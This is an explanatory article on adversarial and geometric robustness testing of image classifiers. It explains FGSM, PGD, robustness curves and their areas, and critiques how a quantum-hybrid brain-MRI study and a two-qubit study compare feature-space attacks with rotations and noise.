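# Comparing robustness to feature-space perturbations and to image-level geometric transformations

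## Perturbations, budgets and robustness curves

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "tumour". Its robustness is the extent to which its answers stay the same, or stay correct, when the picture changes in ways that should not matter. Interest in robustness grew after Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that neural networks misclassify adversarial examples, inputs that differ only slightly from ones they classify correctly. Researchers have since tested classifiers with many kinds of changes, or perturbations, including faint patterns computed to cause an error, random noise, rotations, shifts and changes of colour.

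Image-level tests change the picture, while feature-space tests change the numbers that a network has already computed from it. Running both on one classifier gives two scores, often both between 0 and 1. A higher score on one test rarely means that the classifier is more robust to that kind of change, because the two tests measure strength in different units and search for harmful changes in different ways.

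### From pixels to a label

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 150,528 numbers, which most programs scale to lie between 0 and 1. An encoder, usually a neural network already trained on many other images, turns that list into a much shorter one, the feature vector. A classifier then assigns a class to the vector. *SAFE Quantum Machine Learning with Variational Quantum Classifiers* (Chen, Giudici and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for brain scans, with 512 numbers in the vector.

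A tester can alter an image's pixels before the encoder computes a vector from them, or alter the vector itself. A change made directly in feature space, the space of all such vectors, may produce a vector that the encoder would not compute from any image.

### Measuring a change and searching for a harmful one

Researchers use a norm to measure the size of changes that add something to each number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm allowed in a test.

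Adding 0.1 to every entry of a 512-number vector gives a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.1 × √512, or about 2.3. Adding 0.1 to all 150,528 pixel values of an image gives the same L-infinity norm but an L2 norm of about 39. The units also differ, since 0.1 is a tenth of the way from black to white for a pixel but a tenth of a standard deviation for a standardised feature (one rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

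The simplest attack under an L-infinity budget is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss, which is large when the prediction is bad. The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which to change each entry of x to raise the loss. The attack ignores the gradient's size, so each entry moves by exactly ε. The attack works because these small changes add up. If a linear unit has n weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts its output by εmn, which grows with n even though no entry moves by more than ε. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%.

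For two-class logistic regression, FGSM finds the most harmful change that the budget allows. For a deep network it is only an approximation, since it follows the slope at one point and takes a single large step. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), stress that its designers wanted speed, not the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead:

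xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Testers often run PGD from several random starting points. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits the method to Madry and colleagues and describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

More steps do not guarantee a stronger attack. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested a small neural network that detects phishing links. Its accuracy, averaged over the tested budgets, was 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD, although PGD takes more steps and should have lowered accuracy further. They attribute this to the step size. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, while the budgets ran up to 0.3.

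Geometric transformations need a different description. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate the picture by an angle θ about its centre and then shift it, so that the pixel at (u, v) moves to

(u cos θ − v sin θ + δu, u sin θ + v cos θ + δv).

The tester bounds the angle θ (unrelated to the model parameters θ above) in degrees and the two shifts in pixels. A slight rotation usually looks harmless to a person but can be very large in an L2 or L-infinity norm, because it changes pixel values along every edge in the picture. Because there are only three parameters, a computer can try every combination on a grid. This is infeasible for a 512-number vector, because even two values per entry give 2⁵¹² combinations.

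### Three things called a feature-space attack

The phrase "feature-space attack" has at least three uses. In the simplest, the attacker adds a perturbation to the feature vector, within a budget measured in the vector's own units. The perturbed vector need not correspond to any image, so "feature-space perturbation" is a fair name for this kind of attack.

Other researchers change an image's pixels in order to move its features. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, cite 2019 work in which Inkawhich and colleagues imitated the feature representation of a chosen wrong class and found that the resulting images were more likely to fool other models too.

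Xu and colleagues use "feature space" in another sense, for an attack that changes a picture's style. They take the activations at an inner layer of a network, treat the mean and variance of each channel as the picture's style, and search for a shift in those statistics that causes an error. A decoder then turns the shifted activations back into a picture, because an attacker normally has no access to the features. In four printed examples, the L-infinity distance between the original and altered pictures ranges from 121/255 to 192/255, where standard benchmarks allow 4/255 or 8/255, yet the pictures look natural. A model's score against this attack is very weak evidence of its score against additive changes to a feature vector, even though papers on either might have "feature space" in the title.

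### How two tests can differ

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an attack by its goal, the changes the attacker can make, and what the attacker knows about the model. This description is useful but incomplete, because FGSM and PGD can share all three under an L-infinity budget and still give different scores. Five differences matter when comparing a feature-space test with a geometric one.

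| | Additive change to the feature vector | Rotation and translation of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Feature units, often standard deviations | Degrees and pixels |
| Dimension of the perturbation set | One per feature, for example 512 | Three |
| Search | Usually one or more gradient steps | Grid, random draws or gradient steps |
| Parts of the pipeline exercised | Downstream classifier only | Encoder and downstream classifier |
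| Models that one can test | With FGSM or PGD, only those with usable gradients | Any |

Perturbation budgets can be in different units even when they share the symbol ε. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses ε for rotations and translations, but there it bounds the entries of a matrix that describes the transformation, and has no fixed relation to an ε on pixels. Budgets in the same norm are not always comparable either. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) always bounds the sum of the absolute pixel changes, but tests its adversarially trained models at budgets of 4 and 12, 2 and 4, or 20 and 255, depending on the model. It interprets the results at the additional budgets separately for each model and never pools them into a common "low" and "high" setting.

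The relative size of a feature perturbation also depends on the scale of the features. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers during training, networks with unbounded activations learned to increase them until the fixed perturbation was small by comparison. A downstream classifier can't do this if the encoder is frozen, and standardising the features gives ε a stable meaning within one pipeline. However, the same ε may represent a different amount of change with another encoder.

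The gap between worst-case and average-case results depends on the dimension of the perturbation set. A worst-case test searches the set for the most harmful change, while an average-case test samples changes and averages the results. For a linear unit with 512 weights of equal magnitude, the worst L-infinity change of size ε shifts the output by 512ε times that magnitude. If each entry instead changes by plus or minus ε at random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the typical effect is smaller by a factor of √512, about 23. With only three parameters, random draws are much less likely to miss a harmful change. An average-case score on rotations and a worst-case score on features therefore differ in test type and dimension as well as in units.

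Rajhans and Khawarev's results on XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, show most clearly how much the strength of the search matters. They attacked it with ZOO, which estimates the gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time and recording the change in the loss. A decision tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so most of these small changes have no effect and the estimated gradient is close to zero. On the phishing data, the model's average accuracy under ZOO was 0.980, almost the same as with no attack. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, it was 0.362. The two attacks had different numbers of queries to the model, but that does not explain the gap, because giving ZOO ten times as many steps left the model's accuracy unchanged.

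A failed attack does not prove that no harmful change exists, so any measured worst-case score is an upper limit on the true score. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use this in *Adversarial Frontiers* to compare two defences. If an attack that needs little compute already pushes the new defence's whole curve below the old one's, they reject the new defence at once, because further search could only lower its curve.

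The last two rows of the table concern what each score measures. An attack on the feature vector bypasses the encoder, so a high score doesn't show whether the encoder would magnify a small change in the image. A rotated image passes through both the encoder and the downstream classifier. If the encoder maps it to nearly the same vector as the original, the classifier is hardly tested, and quite different classifiers can get similar scores for that reason alone. FGSM and PGD tests exclude models without usable gradients, such as decision trees, so the resulting ranking can include fewer models than the geometric ranking printed next to it.

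### Robustness curves and their areas

A robustness score at one budget does not show how robust a classifier is at smaller or larger budgets. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting robustness as a function of ε. At each ε, their curve shows the share of inputs for which some change of size ε or less leaves the classifier wrong. Higher values are therefore worse, though many later papers plot the share still classified correctly, where higher is better. Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which counts any change from the classifier's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. It measures stability, so a classifier that is consistently mistaken can do well on it.

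The area under a curve condenses it into one number. Rajhans and Khawarev use the average height of the accuracy curve:

area = (1 / ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

If the range of ε is long enough for accuracy to reach zero, the area under a worst-case curve equals the average size of the smallest harmful change, in the units of ε. Dividing the area by ε_max gives a unitless number between 0 and 1, but this number still depends on the tester's choice of ε_max.

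Changing the range of strengths can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, model A scores 1.0 up to strength 0.5 and 0.2 beyond it, while model B falls in a straight line from 1.0 at strength 0 to 0.5 at strength 1. Over the range from 0 to 0.5, A has a normalized area of 1.0 and B has 0.875. Over the range from 0 to 1, A has 0.6 and B has 0.75. The ranking switches when the range ends at about 0.62, a value with no significance for either model. Rajhans and Khawarev accordingly warn that their areas are comparable only at the same ε_max. A feature-space curve and a rotation curve cannot share an ε_max, because one is measured in standard deviations and the other in degrees.

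Real curves cross as well. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the error of several published models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, under L-infinity attacks. Four of the models had come out of training methods meant to make them robust:

| Training method | Error at ε = 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
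|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training (training on inputs perturbed to make the model fail) is best of the four at the smallest budget and last, by a very small margin, at the largest. All three budgets are reasonable, since publications typically test CIFAR-10 models at budgets up to 10/255. Risse and colleagues also prove that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse any number of times as the budget grows. For any two finite lists of budgets with no member in common, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. The construction needs only points on a line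 and two cut-off values, with the points spaced so that the two robustness curves rise in alternating steps.

More recent models show the same thing on a larger scale. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a series of L2 budgets and found that 17 of them moved by five places or more. Some of these changes may come from budgets so large that most defences have near-zero accuracy and tiny gaps decide the order. To address this, they compare areas over a single range for all models. The range ends where accuracy reaches zero for a hypothetical defence that uses, for each image, the model that is hardest to fool. This works within one norm, but the resulting ranking does not carry over to another, since the defence that comes first under L-infinity comes sixteenth under L2.

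Rescaling an axis cannot, in general, convert one kind of ε into another. Göpfert and colleagues show that it works for any single linear classifier. If the classifier has weights w, the L2 distance from an input to the decision boundary is always ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the L-infinity distance, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ their Euclidean length. But this factor varies between classifiers. It is about 23 with 512 equal weights, and 1 with all the weight on one feature. With a curved boundary, even a separate factor for each classifier is not enough. Göpfert and colleagues construct a case in which every point lies at the same L2 distance from a parabola, so the L2 curve jumps from zero to one in a single step, while the L1 and L-infinity curves rise in several. If two norms on the same inputs have no general conversion factor, there is little reason to expect one between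 standard deviations of a feature and degrees of rotation.

### Where the range should end

A sensible upper limit on the budget has to come from outside the curve. Risse and colleagues look for one in the data by measuring how close images of different classes come to each other. If the budget is large enough to turn one image into another of a different class, no classifier can be both accurate and robust on that pair. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the smallest L-infinity distance between classes in their samples is 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. A budget of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for the digits but far too large for the traffic signs.

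Strictly, the conflict starts at half these distances, because the midpoint between two images is then within the budget of both and can have only one label. For the traffic signs, half the distance is 0.035, just above the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

The same reasoning applies to other perturbations, but the kind of answer differs. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so digit recognition requires a limit on rotation that many photographs do not. One could also measure distances between classes of feature vectors, but these would depend on the encoder as much as on the images.

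Another option is to make both axes unitless. Levene and Harris (2026) do this in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. They add Gaussian noise to each numeric input in proportion to that input's standard deviation, with noise levels from 0 to 1 standard deviation. They repeat the draw many times and divide the 95th percentile of the error by the error without noise. The curve starts near 1, and a value of 2 means that the error has doubled.

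To compare data sets, Levene and Harris fit each curve with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve common in studies of growth. They then rescale every fitted curve to run between 0 and 1, and compute an index from the fraction of the range over which one curve lies below each of the others. A higher index is supposed to mean more robustness. Their results allow a check against a simpler yardstick, the noise level at which the error doubles:

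| Data set | Noise at which error doubles (standard deviations) | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cancer | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | Above 1 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The two columns nearly contradict each other. The model for cancer deaths has the best index, but its error doubles the fastest. The rescaling explains most of this. The cancer model's fitted curve approaches about 240 times the noise-free error, so a doubling is barely visible once the curve is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The heart-disease curve levels off at little more than twice its noise-free error, so a modest rise takes up much of its scale.

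Dividing by the noise-free error also penalises accurate models. The breast-cancer network has a noise-free error score of 0.020, which even after doubling is well below the heart-disease network's noise-free score of 0.106.

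## Brain-scan classifiers perturbed at the feature vector and at the image

In May 2026 Chen and colleagues ran a feature-space attack and a rotation test on the same brain-scan classifiers and reported both sets of areas in adjacent columns of one table. The best model has an area of 0.70 under the feature-space attack, while every model has an area of at least 0.89 under rotations and shifts. These higher areas don't show that rotation is the milder threat, and the difference in units is only one of the reasons.

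### One encoder and five classifiers

The data are 6,056 MRI images from hospitals in Bangladesh, in three classes of nearly equal size: glioma, meningioma and a general class called "brain tumor". Chen and colleagues crop each image to the brain, resize it to 224 by 224 pixels and pass it through ResNet-18, a widely used image network, with pretrained weights. They freeze the network's weights and remove its last layer so that it returns 512 features instead of a label. They then standardise the features.

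All five classifiers take these 512 numbers as input. Three are long-established methods: logistic regression (the "linear" model), a random forest of 300 decision trees, and a support vector machine (SVM) with a curved decision boundary. The fourth is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), here a small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units. The fifth, the subject of the paper, combines a classical layer with a simulated quantum circuit.

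This hybrid first passes the features through a trainable layer of 512 units and rescales the result to length 1. It then loads the 512 numbers into nine qubits, whose joint state has 2⁹ = 512 components. The circuit rotates each qubit by three trainable angles and entangles the qubits. Measuring each qubit gives a number between −1 and 1, and a final linear layer turns the nine numbers into three class scores. An ordinary computer simulates the circuit without hardware noise. Judging by the layer sizes, the circuit has 27 of the model's roughly 262,700 trainable parameters, and almost all the others are in the classical layer before it.

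Chen and colleagues built the MLP, which has about 264,000 parameters, as a control for the quantum circuit and trained it with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes through the data. They evaluated every model by five-fold cross-validation, splitting the images into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other four. On unperturbed images, accuracy was 0.983 for the SVM, 0.978 for the quantum hybrid, 0.959 for the MLP, 0.938 for the linear model and 0.934 for the random forest.

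### A score for stability

The vertical axis of the robustness curves is a score called Rank Graduation Robustness, or RGR:

RGR = 1 − D(ŷ, ŷᵖ) / G(ŷ)

ŷ is the model's predictions on the original data, and ŷᵖ is its predictions on the perturbed data. D is a distance between the two (a form of the Cramér–von Mises divergence), and G is the Gini index of the original predictions, a measure of how spread out they are. Chen and colleagues compute the score separately for each class, using the probabilities the model gives that class, and average the three scores weighted by class size.

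They write D as a distance between two distribution functions. Taken literally, that distance would not change if a perturbation swapped two patients' scores. In practice the score depends on order. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) describes the whole family of metrics as based on concordance, the extent to which two lists put the same cases in the same order. safeai, a public Python package for these metrics, also uses a concordance-weighted distance.

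Chen and colleagues point out that when the reference values are binary, the formula gives the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. This makes RGR easy to interpret for confident classifiers, whose original predictions are nearly all close to 0 or 1. Suppose a model is almost certain that images A and B are gliomas and that C and D are not. After a perturbation, its glioma scores are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.4 for D. The glioma still has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a glioma and a non-glioma, so RGR is about 0.75. RGR would be about 0.5 if the perturbation scrambled the scores completely, and lower only if it tended to reverse their order.

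The RGR formula does not use the true diagnosis, so RGR, like a margin curve, measures stability rather than correctness. FGSM raises the loss on the true label, so when a model already misclassifies an image, FGSM tends to strengthen the wrong answer, which can make the error look like robustness. The effect is probably small here, because the three models tested with FGSM misclassify only 2% to 6% of the images.

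RGR is also insensitive to changes that preserve the order of the scores. If a perturbation raises the glioma score of every image by a similar amount, RGR stays near 1 even if the predicted diagnosis changes to glioma for dozens of patients. Accuracy under perturbation, which Chen and colleagues do not report, would be more useful to a clinic that acts on the predicted label.

RGR values from different papers may share little besides the formula. The main perturbation in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* is a "tail swap", an exchange of extreme values. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) adds random noise to the model's predictions rather than to its inputs, and the noise has half the standard deviation of the predictions. Two models with the same distribution of predictions therefore have the same expected score, even if they would respond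 differently to noisy data.

### Three tests

Chen and colleagues first add Gaussian noise to the feature vectors, at levels from 0% to 300% of the features' standard deviation. At the top level, the noise is about three times as large as the signal, since a standardised vector of 512 features is typically about 23 units long and the noise vector about 68. The researchers write that the resulting decline confirms the sensitivity of MRI classification to "pixel-level perturbations", but this test leaves the pixels unchanged.

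They also attack the standardised features with FGSM, using IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. They report this test only for the linear model, the MLP and the quantum hybrid, the models for which their set-up supports gradient-based attacks.

The image-level test uses a subset of each fold that keeps the fold's class proportions. The images are rotated and shifted by increasing amounts, with several rotations and translations at each strength. The transformed images go through the same ResNet-18 and standardisation as the originals, and all five classifiers receive the resulting features.

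Each figure below is an area under an RGR curve, given as the mean and standard deviation over the five folds.

| Classifier | Gaussian noise on features | FGSM on features | Rotation and translation of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.8326 ± 0.0027 | 0.4508 ± 0.0057 | 0.8938 ± 0.0095 |
| Random forest | 0.8891 ± 0.0006 | Not tested | 0.9240 ± 0.0130 |
| SVM | 0.9393 ± 0.0052 | Not tested | 0.9389 ± 0.0130 |
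| MLP | 0.9360 ± 0.0056 | 0.6683 ± 0.0224 | 0.9248 ± 0.0091 |
| Quantum hybrid | 0.9409 ± 0.0013 | 0.6961 ± 0.0062 | 0.9163 ± 0.0163 |

In the last two columns, the quantum hybrid leads the MLP by 0.0278 under FGSM but trails it by 0.0085 under rotation and translation. The MLP's lead is smaller than either model's standard deviation across folds, so it could easily be chance.

The spread across folds is only a rough guide to how reliable each model's lead is. Both models are tested on the same folds, so a fold with difficult images may lower both scores without changing the difference between them. Comparing the models fold by fold would be better, but the paper gives only means and standard deviations. If the folds are treated as independent, the hybrid's lead under FGSM is about 2.7 standard errors and the MLP's lead under rotation is about 1.0. The FGSM result is therefore better supported,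 though five folds with overlapping training data are weak evidence for either.

### Comparing 0.70 with 0.92

Chen and colleagues state that the attack level is ε in the feature-vector test and the maximum rotation and translation in the image test, and that these scales are "not directly comparable". They do not claim that rotation is milder. They write that they chose the scales to "produce interpretable robustness curves within each setting", so the heights of the curves are partly a design choice. A tester who wants an informative curve extends the range until the models start to differ, and the area under the curve depends on where that range ends.

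The paper's text does not state the largest ε, angle or shift. Without these limits, even a single column is hard to interpret in absolute terms. For example, an area of 0.92 would be worrying if the scans were rotated by at most 5 degrees, but impressive if they were rotated by up to 90.

safeai doesn't supply the missing values, because its users choose their own list of strengths. Chen and colleagues do not mention the package either, so its details are only a guide to how they may have run their tests. Before computing an area, safeai divides every strength by the largest one in the list, so the units drop out of the final score. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* likewise integrates over a "normalised perturbation intensity" from 0 to 1.

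The smallest strength in the list also affects the area. If it is a tenth of the largest, the calculation covers only the range from 0.1 to 1, so even a perfectly stable model gets an area of 0.9.

According to safeai's *API Reference*, the meaning of a strength depends on the test. It is the standard deviation for Gaussian noise and ε for FGSM. For the HopSkipJump attack, it is the maximum number of iterations, which measures the attacker's effort rather than the size of the change. In the image-level test, safeai uses the same number as the limit on both rotation and translation, although the two have different units. Each point on the horizontal axis therefore combines a rotation limit and a translation limit that nobody matched by their effect on the image.

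FGSM also tailors its perturbations to each classifier, whereas the image-level test gives all the classifiers the same transformed images. In safeai's version, the search for a harmful transformation runs against one separate image classifier and by default tries only three rotations and three translations. The other classifiers are scored on the resulting images, so their scores depend on how far they share that classifier's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they kept the most harmful transformation at each strength or averaged over several.

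Even the vertical axes are less comparable than they look. The linear model's area under the RGR curve for FGSM is 0.4508, whereas RGR is about 0.5 when a perturbation scrambles the predictions. Since the curve starts at 1 with no perturbation, RGR must have been below 0.5 over much of the tested range. This would be expected from FGSM, which in a two-class linear model with weights w lowers the score of every positive case by ε‖w‖₁ and raises the score of every negative case by the same amount. With a large enough ε, every positive case scores below every negative one and RGR reaches 0.

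Random noise has no such effect, and its curve should level off at about 0.5. A severe rotation will probably do the same, since there is no particular reason to expect it to reverse the order of the classes. If so, the quantum hybrid's 0.9163 under rotation is a loss of about 17% of the range from 0.5 to 1, while its 0.6961 under FGSM is a loss of 30% of the range from 0 to 1. Measured from 0 to 1, the rotation loss would be 8%. The adjustment is rough, but it removes a good part of the apparent contrast.

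Sharing units does not make the two feature-space columns comparable either. Every model has an area above 0.83 in the noise test, even though the noise goes up to three standard deviations. Random changes mostly cancel out, so noise of that size typically shifts the output of a linear unit with 512 equal weights no further than an FGSM attack with ε = 0.13 does.

An area also doesn't measure how often a perturbation occurs. A patient's head may well be tilted in the scanner, whereas an FGSM perturbation of the features requires someone with access to the software between the encoder and the classifier. A hospital could reasonably worry more about tilted scans even if FGSM did more damage on a perfect common scale.

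### The radar plot

Chen and colleagues plot their metrics on a radar plot, with one spoke for each metric and one outline for each model. They rescale the scores on each spoke so that the lowest model is at 0 and the highest at 1. This puts every metric on the same scale but discards the size of the differences between models.

The five scores for rotation and translation span 0.045, while the three FGSM scores span 0.245. Rescaling by these spans turns the MLP's lead of 0.0085 under rotation into 0.19, and the quantum hybrid's lead of 0.0278 under FGSM into 0.11. The rotation lead, which could easily be chance, therefore looks larger than the FGSM lead, which is better supported.

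A model's position also depends on which other models are in the chart. The quantum hybrid is at 0.50 on the rotation spoke, but adding a poor sixth model with an area of 0.80 would move it to 0.84.

The FGSM spoke also shows missing data as total failure. The random forest and the SVM have no FGSM score, and Chen and colleagues place both at zero, as they disclose in the caption. If the rescaling covers only the three tested models, the linear model's poor result is at zero too, so the chart doesn't distinguish it from the two missing results. If the rescaling includes the two zeros, the linear model moves out to 0.65, and the two untested models appear far worse than any tested one.

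The zeros distort the radar plot's overall shapes, which are the main reason to draw one. The SVM has the highest accuracy and the highest rotation score, but its outline has a deep notch where its FGSM score should be. The quantum hybrid has no such notch, so its profile looks more even than the SVM's for a reason unrelated to robustness. A break in the outline at the missing score would have been more accurate. Attacks that need no gradients could also have provided a score there, and safeai includes several, such as Square Attack and HopSkipJump.

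### Whether the quantum advantage is larger in feature space

Chen and colleagues conclude that the quantum hybrid's advantage is larger when the perturbation acts on the features than on the image. They cite as evidence the three tests above and a fourth, in which they blur the image regions that matter most to a reference network, patch by patch, and measure how far each model's predictions change. The hybrid's lead over each of the other models is as follows, with negative numbers where it is behind.

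| Compared with | Feature noise | FGSM on features | Rotation and translation | Blurred image regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +0.1083 | +0.2453 | +0.0225 | +0.0403 |
| Random forest | +0.0518 | Not tested | −0.0077 | −0.0252 |
| SVM | +0.0016 | Not tested | −0.0226 | −0.0210 |
| MLP | +0.0049 | +0.0278 | −0.0085 | −0.0124 |

The hybrid leads in every available feature-space comparison but beats only the linear model at image level, which fits the claim. Several of its leads are tiny, however. Under feature noise, its lead over the SVM is less than a third of the SVM's standard deviation across folds, and its lead over the MLP is also smaller than the MLP's standard deviation. The MLP comparison was designed to isolate the effect of the quantum circuit, and in it only the lead under FGSM exceeds both models' standard deviations.

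The word "pronounced" raises the scale problem again, because a lead of 0.0278 under FGSM and a deficit of 0.0085 under rotation are differences on unrelated scales. Comparing their sizes is no safer than comparing the areas themselves. All five rotation scores are close together, so no model could have a large advantage under rotation. Stronger rotations might have widened the gaps or changed the order.

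The proposed mechanism does not explain the pattern either. Chen and colleagues argue that a quantum circuit cannot magnify a small perturbation, because it preserves the distance between any two input states, and that its measurements are bounded. But the downstream classifier receives only feature vectors. A rotated scan reaches it as a displaced vector, just as a noisy vector does, so a guarantee about the circuit would apply equally to both. The displacements may differ in size and direction, but the paper does not report them, although they could be measured in the same units as ε.

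The guarantee also covers only part of the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it applies only once the data are in the quantum state, and that the model's overall sensitivity depends on what comes before and after. The classical layer in front of the circuit has almost all the parameters and can magnify a perturbation before it reaches the circuit.

The MLP is not a perfect control because it lacks two of the hybrid's steps: rescaling the hidden vector to length 1 and reducing it to nine bounded numbers. A classical network with both steps might do as well as the hybrid under FGSM. FGSM may also be a weaker attack on the hybrid, because it takes only one step and the rescaling makes the model's response more curved. Running PGD on both models would test this, but Chen and colleagues report only FGSM.

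### One epsilon for inputs and angles

Chen and colleagues at least plot their two tests in separate panels, whereas Catak, Seo and Cali (2025), in *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning*, plot both attacks on a classifier's inputs and noise inside its quantum circuit against the same ε, and draw a conclusion from the gap between the curves.

Their classifier is much smaller, with two qubits and four trainable parameters. It separates points from the "two moons" data set, which consists of two artificial interlocking crescents in the plane. The model encodes each point's two standardised features as rotation angles of the qubits, and the sign of a measurement on one qubit gives the class. Its accuracy is 88% on the 100 test points used for the attack experiments.

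Catak and colleagues attack the two features with FGSM and ten-step PGD. Their third test, which they call a quantum-state perturbation, instead adds uniform random noise to the rotation angles. All three use the same seven values of ε, from 0 to 0.5. At 0.5, PGD lowers accuracy to about 71%, and FGSM lowers it by a similar amount. The noise on the angles has almost no effect. Averaged over the seven values of ε, accuracy is 81.1% under each gradient attack and 88.4% under the noise, which is slightly higher than with no attack.

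They interpret this as a fundamental asymmetry between classical and quantum representations. They suggest that the vulnerability comes mainly from the classical features, not the circuit's structure, and that designers might use this to build encodings that resist attack.

The encoding undermines this interpretation. If the model uses each feature directly as an angle, adding 0.1 to the feature produces the same quantum state as adding 0.1 to the angle, so the input attacks and the angle noise have the same perturbation set. If the encoding first multiplies each feature by a constant c, noise of size ε on the angle equals a change of ε/c in the feature, and the shared axis is wrong by that factor. Catak and colleagues do not state such a factor. Either way, every change to an angle has an equivalent change to a feature, so robustness to angle noise is not separate from robustness to feature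 changes.

The clear difference is that the input attacks search for the worst-case change, while the noise tests the average case. For a linear score with two equal weights, the worst change of size ε has about two and a half times the effect of a typical uniform draw, and half of the random draws move a point away from the decision boundary. Some draws also push misclassified points back to the correct side, which is enough to explain the apparent improvement under noise of about three extra correct answers out of 700.

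Catak and colleagues come close to this explanation when they observe that the noise moves points in no consistent direction and rarely takes them across the boundary, whereas the gradient attacks push them straight towards it. This explains well why random noise is a weak attack, but it is not evidence that quantum states are hard to attack.

Adding random noise to the features and running a gradient attack on the angles would separate the explanations. If the features serve directly as angles, a gradient attack on the angles must reproduce the input-attack curve exactly, and the asymmetry disappears. Catak and colleagues report neither experiment. They caution that their results come from a simple two-qubit classifier on synthetic data, but a larger circuit would not help if they still compared a gradient attack with random noise.

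## Rotations and translations compared with pixel noise

In 2017, most tests of image classifiers bounded changes to an image by their L2 or L-infinity norm. Engstrom and colleagues instead bounded rotations in degrees and translations in pixels. They titled the first version of their paper *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* because these two operations alone fooled good classifiers. The revised 2019 version shows that the usual method of searching for harmful pixel noise fails on rotations. Later researchers combined noise and rotations in a single test, so they had to decide how much noise to treat as equivalent to one degree of rotation.

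### Limits in degrees and pixels

Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30 degrees either way and shifts to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction, to keep the altered images visually similar to the originals. The shift limit was 3 pixels for MNIST's handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet's photographs. These limits are almost 11% of the width of an MNIST image and 8% of the width of an ImageNet image.

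The worst-case test combined 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 rotation angles, giving 775 versions of each image. An image counted as correct only if the model classified every version correctly. The average-case test used random transformations from the same range. The accuracy of standard models was as follows.

| Data set | No change | Random transformation | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
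| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Rotations and translations have only three parameters, but average and worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 still differ by 58 points. Keeping the worst of ten random transformations closes most of this gap, lowering accuracy to 20.1%.

The grid can still miss harmful transformations, because its angles are 2 degrees apart and its shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on the small images and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet.

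Rotation also pushes the corners of a picture out of the frame, but this is not the main cause of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture and retrained the models. Worst-case accuracy was still 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, shifts alone of up to 3 pixels lower worst-case accuracy to 66.2%, and rotations alone of up to 30 degrees lower it to 24.7%. A limit of 6 pixels or 10 degrees would have given a different gap, so these results don't show that classifiers handle shifts better than rotations in general.

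### Why gradient search fails on rotations

The loss has a computable gradient with respect to the rotation angle and the two shifts, so PGD works in principle on rotations and translations. Engstrom and colleagues ran it for 200 steps from a random start. On CIFAR-10, they also report results for a second model, which they had trained adversarially against L-infinity pixel noise.

| CIFAR-10 model | Random transformation | Gradient search | Worst of ten | Grid |
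|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
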